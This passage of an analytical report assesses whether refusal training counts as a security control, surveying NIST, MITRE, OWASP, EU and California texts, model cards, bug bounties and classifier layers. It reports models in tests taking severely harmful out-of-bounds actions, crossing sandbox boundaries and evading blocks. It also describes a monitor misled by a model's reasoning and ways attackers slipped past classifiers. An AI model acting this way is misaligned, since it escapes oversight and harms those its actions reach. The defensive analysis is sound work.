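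The conditions were also unusual. The same outside partner had built all four exercises, and the prompts directed the models to attack a target without specifying which systems were off limits. Anthropic considers the models' behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But it can also occur without a misconfigured network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions there.

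Simulations allow a comparison between models under similar conditions. In a version of the exercise that models could solve only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. In coding tasks that a model could not complete without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehavior. In the first test, the two newer models also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

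Differences in training probably account for part of the gap. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, and on those tasks it rewarded only accepting failure. The other version's training left out these tasks and also penalized unnecessary questions to the user. Employees found the second version more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. Trained restraint can weaken between versions when a developer makes a model more convenient, and the usual tests may barely show the change.

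Some monitoring would have repeated the model's error. One of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because it relied on the model's written claim that the environment was simulated. With that reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about half of them.

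## How standards and regulations classify refusal training

Several official texts mention refusal training, usually as a "mitigation", and a developer may cite them to argue that it should count as a security control. Some attach conditions that an assessor can hold the developer to. None of them establishes how much protection the training provides, and some of the documents that security teams would most like to cite are still drafts.

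### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

NIST covers the subject most fully in AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which catalogs attacks on AI systems and the known ways to reduce them. Vassilev, the lead author, also wrote the proof about undiscovered bypasses, and a coauthor, Davies, leads the UK institute's red team.

NIST's taxonomy clearly places jailbreaks within security, which the traditional definition does not. For generative AI, it adds "misuse violations" as a separate category and lists prompt injection as the attack that causes them. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly than Willison does, to cover both a user's own jailbreak (direct) and text planted by an outsider (indirect).

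Vassilev and colleagues list safety training among the mitigations for direct attacks, under interventions during pretraining and post-training. They describe its aim as making harmful capabilities harder to reach, which fits the economic standard better than the reference monitor. They also list classifiers, monitoring, identity checks and limits on the number of queries.

A second group, "indirect mitigations", assumes that the model will produce malicious output when malicious people use it, so designers can limit what the model can reach. This group also includes removing dangerous material from the training data and making a model unlearn it. NIST therefore separates missing knowledge from trained refusal, and the tampering experiments also suggest that an assessor should do so. For planted instructions, NIST mentions training a model to trust some sources of instructions over others.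 It warns that current mitigations do not offer full protection, and suggests using several models with different permissions.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason for caution. If a model has any probability of an unwanted behavior, some prompt can trigger it, so training that weakens the behavior without removing it leaves the model vulnerable. The result comes from Yotam Wolf and colleagues, who treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text and a badly behaved one. Suppose training has reduced the odds that the bad source is writing to one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt fits the bad source ten times better than the good one. After n sentences the odds are

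10⁻⁶ × 10ⁿ

which reaches even odds at six sentences. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and real models need not behave like such a mixture. As with Vassilev's own proof, the theorem does not establish how long an attacker would need to find the right prompt.

The taxonomy is more useful to an assessor for its recommendations on testing. People who propose a mitigation should try to break it themselves and measure robustness together with accuracy and other qualities, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another.

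But Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not address how an organization should decide whether to use a system given all this. They make no recommendation about acceptable risk, and the guidance is voluntary. A developer can cite AI 100-2 to show that safety training is a recognized mitigation, but not as evidence that a particular model's training works.

On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index for them. Comments are open until December 18. Until NIST finalizes it, the March 2025 edition is the final text to cite.

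### NIST's unfinished guidance on controls

NIST is writing overlays to apply its control catalog to AI. Each overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes five, covering language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the security of AI developers. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the project's name to comply with an executive order. Older documents keep their original wording, so an assessor will come across both terms.

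The published overlay material consists of a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that sort or forecast things and do not write text. The outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), was a request for comments on structure and on which controls to include. A developer therefore cannot yet claim that its refusal training satisfies the overlay for language models.

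The planned scope may also fit refusals poorly. NIST says the overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, but does not mention the misuse category from its own taxonomy. Training an email assistant to ignore planted instructions fits this scope easily, but training a chatbot to withhold instructions for a poison does not, because it protects people other than the users.

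The preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI components, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. The framework lists outcomes for an organization to achieve and leaves the choice of safeguards open. An organization could offer safety training as one means to an outcome, but would still have to show that the training achieved it. The draft may also change considerably, since NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports more than 1,400 comments on it.

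Refusal training fits most naturally in NIST's draft AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, whose second version came out in January 2025. The draft is for developers whose models could help someone cause serious harm. It gives training a model to decline harmful requests as an example of a safeguard against misuse, and lists preventing model theft as a separate objective. It also asks developers to measure misuse risk and make sure they have managed it before deployment.

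An official mapping between AI 800-1 and the control catalog would largely settle where refusal training belongs. In January 2026, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) described such a mapping as potentially useful to developers but dependent on resources. For now, an organization that wants to link refusal training to a NIST control has to justify the link itself.

### MITRE, OWASP and industry standards

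MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalog of attacks on AI and ways to counter them. Version 2026.07 has a more specific entry, "Generative AI Model Alignment", which is mitigation AML.M0022 in the category "Technical - AI". The methods it lists include supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization.

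This entry covers much more than refusals. Its goals include reducing bias and false statements and, for agents, keeping actions within the assigned task. A developer could therefore truthfully cite AML.M0022 for training that does nothing to resist jailbreaks. An assessor should ask which behavior the developer trained and which attack the training is meant to stop.

MITRE also says developers should combine alignment with guardrails and written instructions to the model, evaluate it continually, and retrain when they find failures. Because fine-tuning can remove what a model learned earlier, anyone who fine-tunes it needs a plan for testing the new version. A company that buys a model and fine-tunes it on its own documents would therefore need test results for the fine-tuned version.

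OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first in the 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*. It treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and says that preventing it requires continuing updates to a model's training. But most of the measures it recommends apply elsewhere in the application. They include filters, least privilege, human approval for risky actions and adversarial testing.

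OWASP is firmer in its entry on leaked system prompts. It says that training a model not to reveal its prompt can be effective but does not guarantee that the model will comply, so it prefers an independent check of the output. It also tells developers not to delegate critical controls, such as checks on what a user may access, to the language model. Those controls should give the same result every time and be auditable. An organization following this advice could still use safety training, but could not rely on it to control access to data such as payroll files.

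The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses the category closest in name to "behavioral alignment training". Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes "capability limitation", which is meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, from "behavioral alignment", which is meant to stop people from drawing it out. The report puts fine-tuning on example refusals in the behavioral group. It is an industry text with no official force, but when a developer documents only that it applied "model-level mitigations", an assessor can use the distinction to ask which of the two it used, since they fail in different ways when someone has the weights.

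Two broader standards offer less direct support. In December 2025, ETSI, a European standards organization, published EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. Its 13 principles cover matters such as threat assessment, infrastructure, testing, updates and monitoring, but none is specifically about safety training. The standard does call for security testing before release and for systems that can withstand adversarial attacks, whatever method the developer uses to achieve this. A developer could therefore present safety training as part of how it meets the standard.

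The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 domains, including model security. Because the title includes the word "control", a supplier may be tempted to describe everything it reports under the matrix as a security control. Each objective states a result that an organization should achieve, and companies can report against the matrix through a self-assessment questionnaire. If a supplier offers refusal training in response to an objective, the buyer should ask to see attack results for that objective, because a completed questionnaire doesn't show whether the supplier's answer is a good one.

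### The European code separates safety from security

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, explicitly covers refusal training. Its Safety and Security chapter is for companies whose models pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act, meaning large-scale risks to society. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it meets the act's binding obligations.

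Commitment 5 concerns safety mitigations, such as filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, limiting access, and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Commitment 6 concerns security mitigations, which protect the model from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release. A signatory must state which attackers these are meant to stop, including outside groups and insiders. Refusal training belongs under Commitment 5 and could not satisfy Commitment 6, because a model's refusals do not stop an employee from copying its weights.

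Despite this division, Commitment 5 asks for safety mitigations to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, taking into account how the company releases the model. Signatories have to assess whether people could get around a mitigation or turn it off, and whether it may become less effective over time. The code sets no maximum attack success rate, so the company has to justify its own standard in a report to the EU's AI Office.

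The release condition matters most for open weights. Refusal training on a hosted model that customers cannot fine-tune might meet the code's robustness requirement if it does well against adaptive jailbreaks. If the company publishes the same weights, it also has to consider people who fine-tune them. Because fine-tuning attacks work so well, refusal training alone would do little to meet the requirement for a dangerous open model.

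According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, the code accepts that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models. Refusal training would count as a safeguard before release, but it may not last once people have the weights.

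### California requires a description

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, takes a lighter approach, requiring large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks and how they use outside parties to assess whether the mitigations work. The framework must separately describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights. Like the European code, the act treats protecting the weights and reducing harm from the model's use as different subjects.

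The statute does not require refusal training or specify how strong it must be. It does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, so a buyer has some reason to take a published claim more seriously than ordinary marketing. But a vague, accurate statement, such as that the company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, could comply even if it omits how often the models fail to refuse them.

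### The categories side by side

The last column gives the evidence most relevant to safety training, which is sometimes a recommendation and sometimes a duty.

| Document | Date and status | Category given to safety training | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev and colleagues) | March 2025, final, voluntary | Mitigation for direct prompting attacks; training is also a mitigation for planted instructions | Adversarial testing, including by the people who propose the mitigation |
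| NIST control overlays (NIST) | In development, page updated October 2026 | No finished overlay for language models | Not yet set |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (Megas and colleagues) | December 2025, preliminary draft | Organized by security outcomes | Depends on the outcome |
| NIST AI 800-1 | January 2025, second draft | Safeguard against misuse | Measurement of misuse risk before deployment |
| ATLAS (MITRE) | Version 2026.07 | Mitigation AML.M0022, "Technical - AI" | Continual evaluation, and new tests after fine-tuning |
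| OWASP Top 10 | 2025 edition | Part of preventing jailbreaks; no substitute for independent controls | Adversarial testing |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | December 2025, standard | No principle of its own | Security testing before release |
| AI Controls Matrix | July 2025, industry framework | Possible means of meeting a control objective | Answers on how the organization meets each objective |
| EU code of practice | July 2025, voluntary | Safety mitigation (Commitment 5) | Robustness to jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given the release strategy |
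| California frontier AI law | September 2025, binding | No technique named; the law refers to mitigations | A public description, including any outside assessment |

When these texts explicitly classify safety training, they group it with measures against misuse or manipulation of the model. The texts that address theft of the weights treat theft separately. They also tend to recommend combining training with other measures, and the more specific ones call for evidence from people who have tried to defeat the training.

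### "Mitigation" and "control"

The documents don't support reading "mitigation" as an official judgment that safety training is too weak to be a control. MITRE also classifies restricted permissions, activity logs and the isolation of an agent's components as mitigations, and security engineers would call all of these controls. MITRE often uses the word "controls" in those entries. It describes guardrails as "safety controls" and puts them in the same technical category as alignment, even though many guardrails are models that attackers can also fool.

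A mitigation reduces a particular threat, and a catalog of threats can list one without requiring anyone to use it. A security control, in NIST's sense, is a measure that somebody has prescribed. Least privilege is listed as a mitigation in ATLAS and as a control in NIST's catalog, while safety training is listed in ATLAS but not in NIST's catalog.

The European code uses "mitigation" for both safety and security measures, so the adjective distinguishes them. Changing "safety mitigation" to "security mitigation" in a compliance document would move refusal training into a commitment about protecting the model from theft. Using "control" instead of "mitigation", however, might only reflect the writer's habits. An assessor should check which requirement each label refers to.

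A supplier can accurately say that its refusal training is an instance of the alignment mitigation in ATLAS, or that the EU code lists such training as an example of a safety mitigation. Calling the training a "NIST-approved security control" would be wrong, because NIST has not approved any model's refusals and AI 100-2 leaves the decision about risk to the organization.

That organization may still prescribe safety training as a control of its own. It could require, for example, that a hosted model resist a stated class of requests from customers who can prompt it but not fine-tune it, and set a maximum success rate for adaptive attacks. It would then have to name someone to run the test, repeat it after each model update, and decide what happens if the model fails.

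## How model cards and bug bounty rules describe safety training

An organization that sets its own requirement for safety training usually starts with the developer's published documents. A model card, or system card, is the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. A safety framework explains which abilities require which precautions, and bug bounty rules list the flaws a company will pay outsiders to report. Leading developers describe refusal training in their model cards as one safeguard among several. In their bounty rules, they mostly treat jailbreaks separately from ordinary security flaws, and they don't guarantee in either kind of document that refusals will always work.

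### What Anthropic means by "safeguards"

The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses "safeguards" in more than one sense. In the summary, Anthropic describes Mythos as the same model as Fable with "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity, but in the introduction it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". The card also reports that Mythos refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Mythos clearly has refusal training, so "safeguards" in the introduction must mean the classifiers and other protections around the model.

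The same page of the card says that a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic uses for testing, also lacks "any safeguards". This version does lack the training to refuse, and Anthropic gives outside testers models with that training, without it, or both. A risk assessment that repeats the phrase "no safeguards" could therefore refer to either of two very different models. The opposite mistake is to read "strong safeguards" and attribute the effects of classifiers to the training.

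Anthropic's argument for releasing Fable to the public depends on those outer protections. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Only organizations that pass a review can get Mythos. If Anthropic thought the training the two models share was enough for the general public, it would have little reason to restrict Mythos.

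The argument might not hold without the training. After the Fable 5 recall, Anthropic listed training the model to decline dangerous requests as one of several defenses, none perfect alone, and called classifiers "particularly important". It has not published a version of the argument that leaves out the training.

In tests of refusals, Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than recent Claude models on single harmful requests and about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, improved both results. A company building on the model writes its own system prompt, so it should test with that prompt rather than assume the same improvement. Anthropic reports its harmful-request tests separately from its tests of resistance to attack, so a good score on the first is not by itself evidence that the safeguards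 resist jailbreaks.

### Where OpenAI relies on training

The "Security Controls" section of OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra describes how the company protects customer data, model weights and its infrastructure with access controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and programs to detect intruders and disloyal staff. The section doesn't include refusal training, and OpenAI describes the model's safety training elsewhere, as "one layer of defense" against catastrophic misuse. The EU code divides the subject in much the same way. A supplier who calls Astra's refusals a security control is using the term more broadly than OpenAI does.

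OpenAI's reliance on training varies with the threat. For biological misuse by ordinary customers, it relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to create friction, because it expects an attacker would need help many times. It has also trained Astra with a stricter set of refusals that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Under this setting, Astra refuses most cybersecurity work that has both good and bad uses. This makes training a more useful safeguard only if monitoring identifies the right accounts.

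OpenAI relies first on training to prevent harm that the model might do on its own initiative. It calls alignment the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. OpenAI wrote in its pre-release announcement that such monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

The evidence for safety training is encouraging but incomplete. In one test, a model doing office work met a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, a second model had just blocked one of the tested model's commands as unsafe. Astra never tried to evade the block, while Sol did so in 5 percent of runs. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training was complete, so Astra could not have been trained on them. The barriers in the first test were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI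 ran it without the safeguards outside the model, many of which would plausibly have stopped it. OpenAI warns that a test with no failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Refusals that count as correct answers

When OpenAI measures how dangerous a model could be, it gives refusals no credit at all. A model that declines a question about laboratory work scores zero on it, which can make the model look less knowledgeable than it is. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score in which every refusal counts as a correct answer. These are Astra's results on the four biology tests that OpenAI uses for its "High" level, with the score that would suggest the model had reached it:

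| Test | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Fixing errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Knowledge that few people outside the field have | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The result of the third test depends on how refusals are scored. The two scores differ by 16 of the test's 60 questions. Taken at face value, the lower score would put Astra well below the experts' consensus answers. The higher score is an upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, leaves refused questions out of the calculation in its own tests.

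For the more serious "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI also reports results from a helpful-only version of the model. It took the same precaution with gpt-oss, removing the refusals before testing for dangerous abilities. An assessor can likewise treat a low score on such a test as reassuring only if the developer explains how it handled refusals.

OpenAI classified Astra as High in biology and, for the first time with any of its models, Critical in cybersecurity. Its decision to release the model then depended on the safeguards. The card doesn't establish whether they would be sufficient without the trained refusals. OpenAI says its public account of the safeguards summarizes an internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details that could help attackers. The internal report informed the leadership's decision. A large customer could ask to see the relevant parts in confidence, particularly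 to check whether OpenAI had considered what would happen if the refusals failed.

### Other developers and the missing pass mark

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, likewise separates measures against theft of the weights from measures against misuse. It places safety post-training in the misuse group, along with monitoring and account moderation. The framework calls for evidence that these measures are adequate but sets no minimum refusal rate.

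The risk framework that xAI published in August 2025 set a numerical limit. Its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. Outsiders can check whether a model meets a fixed number, but this one still leaves room for a persistent attacker. At a rate of exactly 5 percent, 20 independent attempts would produce at least one answer 64 percent of the time. A model could also meet the limit while always answering one type of dangerous query, if that type made up less than a twentieth of the test.

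Without a fixed number, a developer has to use judgment, which outsiders may find hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest card, complains that the company gathers a lot of data on dangerous abilities and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks the decisions are usually good, and he agrees with the latest one on biology, but he wants to know what higher number would have changed it. Similarly, a card that reports a refusal rate of 91.5 percent is more useful if the developer also says whether 85 percent would have stopped the release.

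Developers of open-weight models face a further difficulty because a model's weights do not include the external safeguards around it. When DeepSeek described its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025, it rated the model's own safety as moderate and reported a much better level when the model ran behind the company's risk control system. A business that downloads R1 gets only the model, so it should use the results without the control system, which apply only to unaltered weights.

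### Working through 91.5 percent

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is OpenAI's best-known figure for Astra, and the system card gives the details needed to interpret it.

OpenAI took the requests from its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which came from attackers such as GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model. The figure is the share of these prompts that failed to get unsafe help from Astra. Attackers could not read a refusal and try something else.

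OpenAI gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 88.4 to 94.4 percent. The width of the interval also gives a rough idea of the size of the test. If p is the refusal rate, h is half the width of the interval and each prompt is an independent trial, the number of prompts is about

n ≈ 1.96² · p(1 − p) / h²

With p at 0.915 and h at 0.03, this comes to about 330 prompts, of which roughly 28 produced unsafe answers. Someone drawing prompts at random from this set would need about 12 on average to get one unsafe answer. The average would be about 9 at one end of the interval and 18 at the other.

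OpenAI's announcement left out that the attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier models, which flatters Astra in the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's later results for two cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, help to put the figure in context:

| Model | Cybersecurity attacks refused | 95% interval | Severe biology attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% | 12.1% |
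| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% | 73.0% |

A customer who read about Astra but bought the cheaper GPT-6 Sol would get a model that let through more than twice as many of the cybersecurity attacks and about ten times as many of the severe biology attacks. Luna scored higher than Sol on cybersecurity. However, a model that refused everything would score 100 percent, and OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, which also affects legitimate requests.

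For that reason, a refusal rate should be reported with a figure for harmless requests. OpenAI provides one for biology, using ordinary test prompts instead of this jailbreak set. Astra's safety score on severe requests was 0.998, up from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 1 is perfect. Its score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. SecureBio found a similar tradeoff when it tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 99 percent.

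The 91.5 percent figure was measured without the classifiers that customers' requests normally pass through, so it probably understates the protection of the full product. It also doesn't measure how useful the unsafe answers were, and it doesn't cover human attackers or projects split into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, and reports those results separately.

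Astra's prompt injection results varied widely with the test used. In OpenAI's automated tests, the model resisted 99.79 percent of planted instructions. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario, and at least one attempt succeeded an estimated 8.5 percent of the time. At a failure rate of 0.21 percent, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success only about 3 percent of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist.

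An assessor should also record the card's date. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three days in September 2026. After it updated one of the alignment tests, the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to evade a block rose from 5 to 7.3 percent. Some models have no full card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card, so a buyer of Terra would need to check which of Astra's tests OpenAI had repeated for Terra.

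### Boundaries and extra obstacles in Windows

Bounty rules and repair policies also indicate what a company believes about its safeguards, because they commit the company to act when a safeguard fails. Microsoft's criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix make the distinction clear.

Under those criteria, a security boundary separates programs and data that have different levels of trust. For example, there are boundaries between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system, and between different users' accounts. If a flaw lets someone cross a boundary and is serious enough, Microsoft commits to fixing it with a security update.

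A defense-in-depth feature makes an attack harder without any such promise. For example, Windows places parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory, which makes flaws harder for an attacker to exploit. Bypassing this feature achieves little without a separate flaw, so Microsoft does not promise to issue an update for a bypass alone, although it may fix the bypass in a later version.

Trained refusals are like the defense-in-depth feature in that no developer guarantees them. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and laborious to find. Anthropic took a similar position when it launched Fable 5.

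The comparison is too generous in another respect. An attacker who gets past the memory feature gains nothing unless a boundary also fails, but getting past a chatbot's refusals can produce the dangerous text itself, and a classifier that checks the reply may be the only barrier left. An agent with limited permissions is closer to the Windows case, because a planted email that gets past its training still can't make it hand over a file it is unable to open. So a company has a good reason to treat jailbreaks as less than boundary violations when another control backs up the refusals, and a weaker reason when none does.

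### Who pays for a jailbreak

Microsoft's bounty rules for AI products focus on prompt injections that expose a victim's data or use the victim's privileges. They generally exclude forbidden text shown only to the person who asked for it. Google made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it set up a separate reward program for flaws in its AI products. The program pays for attacks that make a product leak private data or take actions the user did not want. It excludes jailbreaks, which Google asks people to report through the product itself. Google says that addressing problems with a model's content takes long-term work across many reports, which is a poor fit for a program that rewards individual finds.

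OpenAI gave much the same reason when it opened its bug bounty in 2023, saying that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This argument has some merit. A programmer can correct the line of code that lets one user read another's files and then confirm that the fix works. Training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave a hundred variations working, and may also cause the model to refuse harmless requests. If the company paid for every variation, it could spend a great deal without getting closer to a general fix.

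The companies make exceptions where the possible harm is greatest. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge. That year Anthropic also offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of the classifiers it was building to guard against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When Fable 5 returned in 2026, Anthropic started a program to collect reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne, a website where researchers report flaws to companies.

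As part of the new program, Anthropic is creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It will also notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. These commitments are closer to how a boundary violation is handled, but they depend on how severe the result is, and Anthropic has promised no particular response to a minor jailbreak.

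OpenAI's private red teams also grade the jailbreaks they find. For Astra, they first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked work that OpenAI meant to block and, if it did, measured whether it made the model worse at that work. A jailbreak that makes the model less capable is less serious than one that leaves its skill intact, and a simple count of refusals doesn't capture this difference.

These rules broadly match the model cards. A company that calls refusals one imperfect layer would be inconsistent if it promised to fix every bypass, and the special bounties cover biology and cybersecurity, where the cards report the most dangerous abilities. But the bounties test the whole system, not the training alone. A prize may go unclaimed mostly because of the classifiers, and any winning method must have bypassed both the classifiers and the training.

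Model cards and bug bounty rules match least on the other harms that the cards cover. OpenAI's card reports refusal rates for violence alongside those for biology, and Anthropic's covers subjects such as self-harm and child safety. A jailbreak in one of these areas may qualify for neither the ordinary bounty nor a special one, in which case the company has made no public commitment to fix it within a set time. A school or counseling service that depends on such refusals would have to get that commitment in its contract, along with where to send reports and how soon the developer must respond.

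## Choosing the other layers and adding up their strength

Developers don't promise that refusals will hold, so a deployment needs other safeguards for the attacks that get past them. A chatbot mainly needs checks on what it writes and who is using it, while an agent also needs limits on what it can do. Estimating the combined strength of these layers is harder than choosing them, because two safeguards that miss the same attacks protect little better than one.

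### Classifiers around a hosted model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented safety classifiers. To build them, developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The constitution for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes many requests and replies of both kinds, and the developers add translated, reworded and disguised versions. They use this data to train two classifiers, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the reply as the model writes it. The second estimates after every token whether the full reply will be harmful, so it can stop a reply partway through.

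Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours looking for one method that would make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One report seemed to succeed because faulty software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

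Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. They tested it on jailbreaks that worked against a model without safety training. The safety-trained model blocked 14 percent of these on its own and more than 95 percent with the classifiers.

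*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that attackers found in this design. They could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model reply in a code that a classifier reading only the reply could not interpret. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other. The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less.

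The successor judges each reply together with its prompt. To save computing, it begins with a probe, a small calculation on activations the model already produces, and sends only the most suspicious 5.5 percent or so of traffic to a full classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of queries. It used 3.5 percent as much computing as an earlier classifier system. In about 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak.

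The savings are clear, but the evidence that the new system is harder to beat is weaker. Testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system. If the flaw rate had not changed, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 3.7 flaws, and would find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Experts working outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

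A classifier covers only the subjects its developers trained it on, so these results don't measure protection against fraud or self-harm. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time will also miss a harmful project that someone has split across many conversations.

### Accounts, identity and the weights

Account monitoring can catch divided projects and makes refusals more useful. In the earlier example, an attacker who needed 20 forbidden answers had to make about 235 attempts. If each attempt carried a 2 percent chance of a ban, the chance of finishing on one account would be 0.98²³⁵, or less than 1 percent. But an attacker who could open a new account after every ban would need only five or six accounts on average.

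Identity checks, which can range from a payment card to a review of the customer's employer, make each new account harder to get. They fail when someone steals or borrows an account, and they don't reveal what a verified customer intends to do. Bans come after the misuse, so they can interrupt a project that takes weeks but can't take back a single reply that was dangerous on its own.

With tiered access, a provider gives vetted customers a less restricted service, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for security work. This lets the provider block more requests from the public without blocking defenders, but it makes vetted accounts valuable to thieves. Someone who stole the password of a participant in OpenAI's program could use Astra for most of the exploit work that the public service blocks. Vetted accounts therefore need stronger login protection and closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

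All these measures depend on the provider keeping control of the weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers, monitoring or access tiers, and can then remove the refusals. The provider therefore has to restrict which employees and programs can read the weights, and how fast data can leave the servers. For example, at a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a 1.1-terabyte model, about the size of Kimi K2, would take nearly 13 days. That would give the security team time to notice, unless an insider can carry the weights out on a storage drive.

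### Limits on an agent's actions

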